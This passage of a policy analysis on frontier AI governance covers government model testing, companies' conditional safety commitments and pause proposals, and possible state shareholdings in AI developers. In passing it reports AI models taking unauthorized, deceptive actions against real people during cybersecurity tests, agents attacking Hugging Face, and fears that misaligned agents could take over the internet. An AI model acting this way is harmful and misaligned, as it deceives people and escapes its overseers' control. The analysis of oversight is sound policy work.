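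A stock market listing also complicates private warnings to shareholders. American rules restrict a listed company from giving important unpublished information to investors who are likely to trade on it, unless they agree to keep it confidential. Anthropic can still warn Amazon and Google, but it needs confidentiality agreements that cover them as shareholders as well as competitors. Advance notice of a safety discovery can be valuable to a trader, as the fall in Bitcoin's price before the cryptography statement illustrates.

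These pressures don't prevent all sharing. Four of the Forum's six members were already publicly listed when they signed its agreement. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing for a listing when it announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. The company said that only trusted testers would initially get the model's strongest capabilities. A listing probably discourages frank internal records more than it discourages public warnings, because a company can choose the wording of a warning.

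### The government as go-between

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that sharing safety information directly risks breaking competition law, so AI developers need the government or a private governance body as an intermediary. An intermediary reduces this risk only if it withholds commercially sensitive information. In 2023 the US Department of Justice sued Agri Stats, a data company that it accused of helping meat processors exchange sensitive information about prices and output. A government tester could tell every developer about a jailbreak without revealing any developer's release dates.

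OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing under President Biden. The Washington Examiner reports that in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let a Commerce Department centre examine models before release. All five companies accepted outside testing despite having different owners. xAI is not in the Forum, so it may learn about its competitors' safety problems mainly through the government, if officials pass them on.

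An executive order of 2 June expanded the arrangement by creating a voluntary process for giving the government access to the most powerful models before release. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that the administration reduced the proposed period from 90 days to 30 after companies objected. Officials use a classified process to decide which models qualify, and selected "trusted partners" can also get early access. Any partners that develop or sell competing models could gain a commercial advantage from this access, as well as time to prepare their defences.

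Companies may be under pressure to submit their models even when submission is voluntary. In June the government used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on their security before allowing their release, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). A company that has seen this happen to a competitor has a strong reason to submit its next model, whatever its charter says.

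On 4 August the White House met AI companies to discuss a detailed framework for these reviews, but it did not plan to publish the framework. Nolan reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk, although a person familiar with the briefing said that neither of those terms had a clear definition. Officials can hold a submitted model in a high-security environment, and the developer's employees may have only limited access to it during the review.

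SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane had welcomed the prospect of a clear national framework. Smaller developers were less happy. Some attended the White House meeting, but Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were present for the discussion of the framework itself. The framework also seems not to cover developers of open-weight models. They avoid the delay of a review, but customers might prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

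This objection has little to do with whether a charity or a founder controls a company. Mistral and Cohere can't learn from a framework they haven't seen. If the framework helps the largest developers fix their models and win government customers, companies outside it may become less safe and less competitive. Publishing the general criteria while keeping particular vulnerabilities secret would answer much of the objection.

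A public tester can also notice problems that individual developers miss. In July Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during cybersecurity tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards, so the numbers don't measure how often ordinary users would see this behavior. But the tests revealed a similar problem in both companies' models without either company having to report it to the other.

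In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute says it now wants to help developers agree on best practices that could later become formal standards. Because the institute is not trying to impose requirements, developers may be more willing to confide in it than in the American government, which has tested Anthropic's models while fighting the company in court over their military use.

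## Promises to pause or slow down if others do

A company gives up much less by warning a competitor about a jailbreak than by delaying its own best model. Some frontier companies once promised to hold back a dangerous model whatever their rivals did, but the leading developers' promises now depend, to varying degrees, on what their rivals do. A conditional commitment, under which a company takes a safety measure only if its competitors do too, could let them all slow down together, but it could also leave each of them waiting for the others.

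### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

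In the race model, a team with very low enmity would behave this way, since it doesn't mind losing to a careful rival. But OpenAI judges for itself whether the rival shares its values, how careful the rival is and how close the rival is to AGI. OpenAI would also have to admit that it was behind.

The Charter clause containing the promise was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California requires the company to publish the Charter and use its principles. However, Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had dropped the promise from its latest principles. Altman had written on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution is to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. Someone who believes this would hesitate to help any single project reach AGI first, however careful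 it was.

OpenAI does not seem to have explained why it has never used the clause. For years it could say that no rival was ahead, but that is harder to say now that *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic as winning the race. OpenAI could still answer that Anthropic is not careful enough, or that Anthropic's chance of building AGI within two years is below 50%. The directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 came closest to using the clause when they approached Anthropic about a merger, though there is no sign that they invoked it. Competition law is another obstacle to using the clause.

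Ownership may have mattered too. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes the clause and the cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. The cap reduced what investors stood to lose if OpenAI stepped aside, because their returns were already limited. OpenAI abolished the cap in October 2025 and dropped the clause from its principles six months later. This timing is consistent with ownership having influenced the decision, but OpenAI also had far stronger competitors by then than in 2018.

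### How safety frameworks came to depend on rivals

Under most early safety frameworks, if a model had a certain dangerous capability, the company would not go further until it had certain safeguards. Between February 2025 and February 2026, four of the largest developers published frameworks in which other companies' conduct is also a factor.

Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that some precautions do little for society unless all the relevant developers take them, and that its own adoption of them may depend on what the others do. In its framework that month, Meta reserved its strictest response, stopping development, for a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. A Meta model would not meet that condition if a competitor had already released one that was just as dangerous.

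OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception that lets it lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

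Anthropic made the biggest change, on 24 February 2026. It had previously promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes that commitment as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

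For AI that could automate AI research, what Anthropic plans to do alone differs greatly from what it recommends for the whole industry. It plans to fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish the results. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover the company's own staff, including the chief executive.

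| Company | Who controls it | How rivals' conduct counts | Procedure for relying on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Founders | It may not adopt some precautions if others don't | None comparable to OpenAI's |
| Meta | Founder | It stops development only for dangers unique to its model | None comparable to OpenAI's |
| OpenAI | Charity | It may lower safeguards after a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | Confirm, announce, and stay more protective than the rival |
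| Anthropic | Trust and founders | It promises to delay only if it has a clear lead or its close rivals are all careful | Board and trust must approve a risk report that relies heavily on rivals' risks |

### The case that Anthropic left out

In an appendix, Anthropic makes three promises that depend on what its competitors do. All three concern "highly capable" models or the precautions around them. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

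- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their overall safety and delay until it does.
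- If one competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay in a close race if even one serious competitor is careless. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google might all be careful while SpaceX builds an equally capable model with weak safeguards. Anthropic would then have no lead, and not all of its competitors would be careful, so its promises would not require it to wait. A conditional holder with several rivals would be in the same position in the Hold or Skip game.

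Anthropic's stated reason is that stopping alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

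In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who led drafting the policy, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if others did not make similar commitments. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving many people the impression that it had bound itself. One commenter on Karnofsky's piece quoted an earlier explanation of such policies, in which developers would delay "if needed" to get their safeguards ready, and thought it would be odd to take this to mean they would delay only if everybody else did.

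*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The honesty argument is good if Anthropic would have broken the old promise. But a company that publicly breaks a clear promise has to explain itself to its staff and customers, and Anthropic removed that pressure before it had to choose whether to keep the promise.

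Under the policy's current rules, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could not have vetoed the change, because changes require the board's approval but only consultation with the trust. Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

### Anthropic's plan to slow the frontier

Just over three months after revising its policy, Anthropic began to campaign for the joint restraint on which its conditional promises depend. On 4 June it called for the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The company's main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human help. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier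 AI* describes the proposal as a request to agree on a brake before anyone needs it.

In September, Amodei (2026) turned this into a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, those countries' governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. Amodei said he had changed his mind about speed because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, as it helped to build its successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a large group of misaligned agents could behave. He thought a more capable group might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

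Anthropic took the same position with investors in its October prospectus. As Mowshowitz reads the document, it made an exception only for the evaluators. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A shareholder could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic took the danger seriously and would not give up much of its lead alone.

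On 30 November, eleven days after its shares were due to start trading, Anthropic went somewhat further. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the announcement, lists the new voluntary steps alongside the laws that Amodei wants:

| Subject | What Anthropic is doing alone | What Amodei wants for every frontier company |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | They have started work | Evaluators inside every company, like bank supervisors |
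| Using a new model to improve the next | A 14-day wait | A legal wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first |
| Training | A delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, before pretraining its next model | Thresholds that block training if safety has not kept up |
| Release | No general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve | Independent tests, with power to block a release |

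Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and security. Amodei calls the steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the 14-day wait could get longer.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He calculates that if AI needed six more generations to escape human control, six such waits would delay the escape by 84 days. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop whether or not its competitors do. This position is now called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and Mowshowitz and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin have defended it against the writer Scott Alexander.

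Amodei (2026) considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes AI can be built safely. He adds in parentheses that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This is an unconditional promise of a sort, but it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, so nobody outside the company could show that they had broken it.

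The training delay is more substantial than the 14-day wait. Amodei points out that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a 13-week lead and delayed alone for six weeks, it could lose nearly half of that lead.

### How the rivals responded

OpenAI was initially cool to the idea in June. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes an OpenAI report, published the day before Anthropic's, in which the company argued that democratic governments, and "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules. Anthropic also wants governments involved, so the two positions are closer than they sound, but OpenAI's gives a company less to do while it waits for a law.

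*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It describes each company as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Kaplan. Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reports that staff at Google and Meta signed too. Altman said that week that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

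Amodei's September plan drew quicker and warmer responses. Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed within hours, according to Parekh, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. Meta does not seem to have responded as a company. Less than three weeks later, Zuckerberg drafted the White House accord, which contains no limit on speed.

A company can agree with an essay without giving anything up. OpenAI has at least paused some work on its Astra model, but Google and SpaceX do not appear to have announced any delay to match Anthropic's.

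### Does ownership explain the promises?

Companies with unusual ownership structures made the most demanding promises. OpenAI had no shareholders when it offered in 2018 to step aside for a rival, and the board of an ordinary company would be unlikely to approve such an offer. Anthropic was already planning its trust when it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023.

Ownership does much less to explain who dropped or weakened such promises. Within about a year, four companies adopted frameworks that took account of rivals, though one was overseen by a charity, one by a trust and two by their controlling founders. Anthropic revised its policy almost nine months before it had any public shareholders, and the trust was in place throughout. Its leaders may already have been thinking about a listing, but competition is a simpler explanation and applies to all four companies.

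Still, only OpenAI and Anthropic set themselves a clear procedure for using these exceptions. Perhaps a charity or a trust makes it harder to drop a precaution quietly, or perhaps the two companies employed more people who cared about the wording.

The September responses match the companies' business interests more closely than their ownership. Microsoft and Nvidia both have dispersed ownership, but Nadella supported the plan and Huang opposed it. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every frontier AI company and would probably lose sales if they all slowed down.

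Anthropic's own delay is the best argument for founder control, because shareholders could not have voted Amodei out for it. However, a chief executive without special votes can also postpone a training run, and the shareholders did not seem to mind the delay. Parekh reports that the shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading on the news, which would have added roughly $130 billion to the company's value. One morning's price is weak evidence, and investors may have been betting that the proposed laws would suit Anthropic, but the rise does not suggest that public shareholders punish every act of restraint.

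### Who gains when everybody slows down

The leading company has an obvious reason to favor a general slowdown. If Anthropic is 13 weeks ahead and every company stops for six weeks, it is still 13 weeks ahead and has spent less on the race. Trent (2026) says in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Amodei's talk of slowing the frontier "functions like a moat". TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* reports that critics in the industry and the White House made the same complaint about the June proposal. Amodei's September essay gives these critics some support, since he says one benefit of coordination is that it would gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage.

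No leading company would sign an agreement that threw away its lead, so a workable agreement to pause will usually suit the leader. The leader could still use it to protect its position. Companies that are behind also have a reason to favor a pause, because it gives them time to catch up if they break it. Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models, and he launched xAI less than four months later.

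Whether the leader keeps its advantage also depends on what the rule limits. A rule that slows every company by the same amount preserves the leader's advantage. A ceiling on capabilities stops the leader first, and the others can close the gap while it waits. Amodei's proposed law would impose a version of this ceiling by blocking a more capable model until its safety had improved to match. Anthropic might still stay ahead if its safety work were also the most advanced, but it could not count on keeping a 13-week lead.

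The steps Anthropic takes alone are the best evidence of its sincerity, since they use up its lead without slowing anyone else. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is true in some cases but not others. He also doubts Amodei's strategy of leading by example, because a company that stays ahead to set an example makes its rivals speed up too. Amodei acknowledges this tension.

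### What a rival's owners would need to see

If Google paused because Anthropic had promised to pause too, and Anthropic secretly carried on, Google would fall behind for as long as it took to find out. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so if Google relied on those reports it could lose that much time, which may be more than the gap between the two companies. An evaluator inside Anthropic who reported every week would reduce the loss to about a week. This is the strongest argument for Amodei's first step, which he calls the key to verifying any commitment on pace.

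Under Anthropic's 14-day wait, its staff may use a new model for safety and security work but not for research that makes future models more capable. The same coding assistant can do both kinds of work, and a tool that finds errors in training code helps with both. To check compliance, evaluators would need records of who used the model, for what, and with how much computing power. The logs that Anthropic plans to keep of all critical development work could supply these. A delay in pretraining should be easier to check, because a large training run uses a huge amount of computing power. Amazon and Google, which rent computing to Anthropic, might notice such a run. But Anthropic has no similar way to notice one at Google, which has its own data centres.

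Evaluators must also be able to tell competitors what they find. They could avoid revealing secrets by reporting only whether a company had kept its promise. Anthropic's rules for the outside reviewers of its risk reports are a reasonable start. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and their income should not depend entirely on it and similar companies. A rival's owners would probably also want to know that Anthropic could not dismiss an evaluator who reported a violation.

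The terms of the promise need to be clear enough to check. Outsiders can tell whether a company trained a model above a stated size before a stated date, but they cannot easily tell when Anthropic has "strong evidence" that all its competitors are careful, or when OpenAI thinks a rival has a better-than-even chance of building AGI. Rivals would also need notice before a company withdrew. Anthropic can end its experiments whenever it likes, but if it had to give 60 days' warning, a competitor that had paused could restart its own work in time.

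*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. Companies might not avoid the problem by announcing conditional promises separately. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, an American publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive told investors on a conference call how it would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, even though the rival had not agreed to anything. A promise about safety is easier to defend than one about prices, but a company's lawyers would notice that both are offers to hold back if a rival does the same.

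Verification does not have to be perfect. In the Hold or Skip example, a company that prefers to hold if its rival does can hold without being certain that the rival will. But owners who care less about outsiders would need better evidence before they agreed to pause.

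## Government shareholdings in AI companies

A government with shares in every frontier company could, in principle, ask all of them for the same safety test or pause, so no company would have to rely on a rival's promise. Public debate about such shareholdings began in the United States in 2026, after private talks in 2025. But most of the debate was about sharing AI's profits, and only one proposal would give the government much say over the companies' decisions.

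### Four American positions

OpenAI was the first to raise the idea of the US government holding shares in AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a CNBC report that White House officials had been discussing the idea with Sam Altman for over a year. In April 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a "Public Wealth Fund", which would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to American households.

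President Trump confirmed the talks on 5 June. He told reporters about a concept in which the public "essentially becomes a partner with the companies", and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). He did not say how large the stakes would be or whether they would carry voting rights.

Trump's advisers disagreed about where to put the government's shares in AI companies. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them in Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for American children. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund. The choice affects the government's voting power. A fund could vote a large block of shares, while officials would probably have no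 votes if the shares were spread across millions of children's accounts.

Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea. The White House had published no details as of July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). No deal seems to have followed by early December, and the four layers of control in the White House accord do not include a shareholding.

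Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill on 18 June to have the government take half of each large AI company. Roll Call (2026) considered it unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

In early July the Financial Times reported a more specific version of OpenAI's idea. Every leading American developer would give 5% of its shares to a fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth. OpenAI's 5% was worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, and would be worth about $70 billion if the company were valued at $1.4 trillion. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026)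 cites a person familiar with the talks who called them very preliminary, and adds that a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

Anthropic supports the general aim but does not seem to have offered any shares. In a policy paper published in June, it suggested sovereign wealth funds and investment accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens. The findings in Sanders's bill also cite an Anthropic proposal for a fund that would "shape the sector's behavior", which would require more than collecting dividends.

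| Proposal | Size of stake | Votes | Board seats | Veto | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No published terms |
| Sanders | 50% of every class of shares | Yes | As many as the shares can elect | No special veto, but half the votes can block many decisions | In the Senate, and about to lapse |
| OpenAI | About 5% of each leading developer | Not stated | None proposed | None proposed | No known agreement |
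| Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | A policy idea, with no offer of its own shares |

Even if the 5% stake in OpenAI came with ordinary votes, it would give the government little influence, because only the OpenAI Foundation can appoint the company's directors. The holders of the founders' special share at Anthropic, Zuckerberg at Meta and Musk at SpaceX could each easily outvote a 5% shareholder.

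### What half of every class would do

Senator Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would undo nearly every control structure in the AI industry. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI services, data centres, chips or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue new shares to the government until the government held 50% of every class, regardless of what the company's charter allowed. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, so an investor who had owned 10% would own 5%.

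Founders' special shares would be diluted in the same way. If the share structures otherwise stayed the same, Zuckerberg's 61% of the votes at Meta would fall to about 30%, Musk's 79% at SpaceX to about 40%, and the Anthropic founders' 50.1% to about 25%. The government would also own half of the Class N shares through which the OpenAI Foundation appoints directors, and one of two Class T shares at Anthropic. Neither the OpenAI Foundation nor Anthropic's trust could then choose a board without the government's agreement.

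Under the bill, a seven-member commission would cast the government's votes and place representatives on each company's board. These directors would have to pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and could do so even when it hurt the company financially. They would be better protected than ordinary directors of a company with public-benefit status. But the bill doesn't rank the five goals, so a director worried about jobs and a director worried about cyberattacks could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

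The bill would also make companies such as Alphabet and Meta split their AI businesses from everything else within 90 days. Companies with other businesses could not own an AI company, so Amazon would apparently have to give up its Anthropic shares.

Supporters see control as a main attraction. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, explains that the commission would use its votes to block harmful decisions, and Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. The LPE Project, which publishes work on law and political economy, points out that a fund this large could regularly sell some shares without losing its influence.

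However, one clause prevents the commission from doing much of what a common owner could do to help companies cooperate. The commission may not use its votes in two or more competing companies in a way that coordinates their "competitive conduct", or has that effect. It could probably ask OpenAI and Anthropic to use the same test for biological risks, but telling both to delay their next models by three months would coordinate their competitive conduct. The commission could push each company separately towards caution, but its requests would look more like coordination the more closely they matched.

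### Stakes that governments already hold

The Trump administration has taken direct stakes in more than a dozen companies outside AI, according to American Action Forum, using defense-production law, semiconductor subsidies and loans that it converted into shares.

In the best-known case, the US government agreed in August 2025 to invest $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for a stake of about 10%. It took no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A passive stake like this strengthens whoever already runs the company. If outside investors demanded that a frontier AI company join a safety scheme and the board refused, a government bound by the same terms would normally have to side with the board.

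A golden share gives its holder a veto but very little financial stake. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the American government received one as a condition of approving the purchase. US Steel now needs the president's consent to move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, send jobs abroad, cut promised investment or close certain plants early. The government can also appoint a director. Three months later, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, but dropped the plan after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick objected.

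The US government's golden share in US Steel is probably the most useful precedent for safety, because a golden share lets its holder veto any decision listed in its terms. A golden share in a frontier AI company could require the government's consent before the company released a model that had failed an agreed test. If every company issued the same share, each would know that its rivals faced the same veto. But how the vetoes were used would depend on the judgment of whoever held the shares. The terms at US Steel protect jobs and investment because the administration cared about them, and a president who wanted faster AI could use a veto to stop a company from pausing.

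Chinese authorities invest through large funds and also buy tiny stakes, usually around 1%. State-backed venture funds have invested in AI for more than a decade, and their investments often bring some decision-making rights. Among Chinese AI firms that raised both government and private venture capital, 71% got the government money first, according to a study cited by the Congressional Research Service. In 2021, a state-backed company bought 1% of one of the main Chinese subsidiaries of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and gained one of the subsidiary's three board seats. A state fund bought 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023.

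China's holdings have not produced much visible cooperation on frontier safety. Z.ai has state funds among its early investors, yet it never published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. The small stakes seem to be mainly about online content, and Chinese regulators can already block a model's launch without owning shares. The Chinese record therefore suggests that governments use their holdings for their own priorities, which may not include the dangers that worry Anthropic or OpenAI. It doesn't show that state ownership fails to produce common standards.

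Gulf states already come closer than the US government to being common owners of American frontier AI companies. MGX, an investment company linked to Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The newsletter AI Fire lists it among the backers of OpenAI's record funding round. Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. There is no sign that either fund has asked these companies to agree on anything about safety. Both want returns, and Abu Dhabi also wants data centres at home.

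Such investors can have influence even without votes. In a leaked 2025 message to staff, Dario Amodei conceded that Gulf money would enrich dictators, and worried that the hope of further investment would make Gulf governments harder to refuse. Anthropic nevertheless accepted the money. Weiss raises the same worry about suppliers of capital, but Gulf governments also have foreign policy interests.

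### What a common state owner could add

A safety standard may cost every developer a little and protect all of them from a disaster. An investor in only one developer may fear that it will follow the standard while its rivals don't. An investor in all of them loses much less when business moves from one to another. Under the common-ownership formula in the discussion of race models, a company gives almost no weight to its rival's profits if the shared investor owns 5% of each company, but a weight of at least 0.5 if the investor owns 50% of each. That weight is enough for a commercial company in the Hold or Skip game to hold if its rival does.

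A government that behaved as it should would also care about people outside the companies. A private fund with shares in every developer might want them to cooperate on prices and ignore a risk to the power grid, but a government would have to deal with any resulting blackout.

Board seats could give the government information that it would otherwise get late or not at all. Government testers mostly see a model shortly before release, when the developer submits it. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, and a director who asked about accidents at every board meeting might have heard of the suspicious activity earlier. With directors at several companies, the government could also notice that two companies had made the same mistake.

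Competition law complicates putting government directors on the boards of rival AI companies. The Clayton Act generally forbids one person from being a director of two competitors, and American enforcers have argued that an investor can break this rule by appointing a different person to each board. It's unclear how the rule would apply to a federal commission. Directors must also keep each company's secrets, so a government director who learned of a flaw at OpenAI could not simply tell Anthropic. The law creating the stakes could permit such warnings, but Sanders's bill doesn't clearly do so.

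The least convincing argument for owning shares is that they would let the government impose a common rule. Congress can already require every developer to pass the same test, including companies in which the government owns no shares, and courts can enforce that law. Shares would be useful mainly where Congress had not acted or where a rule needed to change faster than legislation could, but the government would probably need legislation to acquire them.

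### A regulator that owns shares

One objection to government shareholdings is that they give the government a financial incentive to help the company grow. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. If a government with a 5% stake in a $1.4 trillion OpenAI ordered a safety review that reduced the company's value by 2%, the government's stake would lose $1.4 billion in value.

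The objection that a shareholding gives the government a financial interest in an AI company's profits is probably weaker than it sounds for a small stake, because the US government already collects 21% of taxable corporate profits. If a frontier company earns another $1 billion in taxable profit, the Treasury receives $210 million in tax. A 5% stake would entitle it to another $39.5 million of the remaining $790 million, raising its share of each dollar from 21 cents to about 25. The objection is stronger for a 50% stake, which would raise the government's share to about 60 cents.

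But officials may not treat tax revenue and gains on shares alike. A company that reinvests everything or makes losses may owe little tax for years, while its share price changes every day. Politicians can also take credit when the price rises. Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% by July 2026, and a president whose fund had made that much money might hesitate to delay the company's next product. If families held the shares in their own accounts, many voters would also have a reason to object to a delay.

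Sanders's plan has a related problem. It would pay out 5% of a $7 trillion fund each year, about $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for every American. The $350 billion is about five times Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Mueller that he doesn't expect AI companies to pay normal dividends for a very long time. To pay households $1,000 a year, the commissioners would have to get money from companies that weren't paying dividends or sell shares, and a pause would make both harder.

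A government can also profit from a particular safety decision without owning shares. In 2025 Nvidia and AMD reportedly got permission to export certain chips to China after agreeing to give the US government 15% of the revenue. The export rules exist to protect national security, but under this arrangement the government that decides whether a sale is too dangerous also earns money when it approves one.

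Owning shares in only some of the companies would also give the government a financial reason to favor them. Suppose it holds 5% of OpenAI and nothing in Anthropic, and delaying Anthropic's next model would move $10 billion of value from Anthropic to OpenAI. The delay would increase the value of the government's shares by $500 million. If the government held 5% of both companies, it would gain nothing. Altman's insistence that every leading developer should contribute shares is therefore an improvement on a stake in OpenAI alone, although the government would still lose money from a rule that slowed all of them.

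Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, worried in Semafor's *Debatable* that the government would be tied to one or two companies when a better one came along. The Financial Times reported OpenAI's offer days after Washington had delayed the release of GPT-5.6, and an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it looked like a political move to gain favor. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI made the offer to get a faster review, and Altman had raised the idea long before. But competitors would have good reason to suspect it, and they would be less willing to share information with a reviewer they distrusted.

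Foreign governments would also be suspicious. After the Intel deal, Intel warned its investors that having the US government as a large shareholder could hurt its sales abroad and expose it to foreign rules on subsidies. American lawmakers had been similarly suspicious of China's 1% stake in a ByteDance subsidiary, which they cited as evidence that Beijing could influence TikTok. Since even a 1% stake caused distrust, European officials would probably want to run their own tests on models from companies that the United States partly owned. International agreement would then need even more verification than it does now.

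A government that controls its own AI companies can carry out a promise to slow them down. State ownership could therefore make an agreement easier to keep, although it could also make other parties less likely to believe that the government will keep it.

### Public plants and private plants

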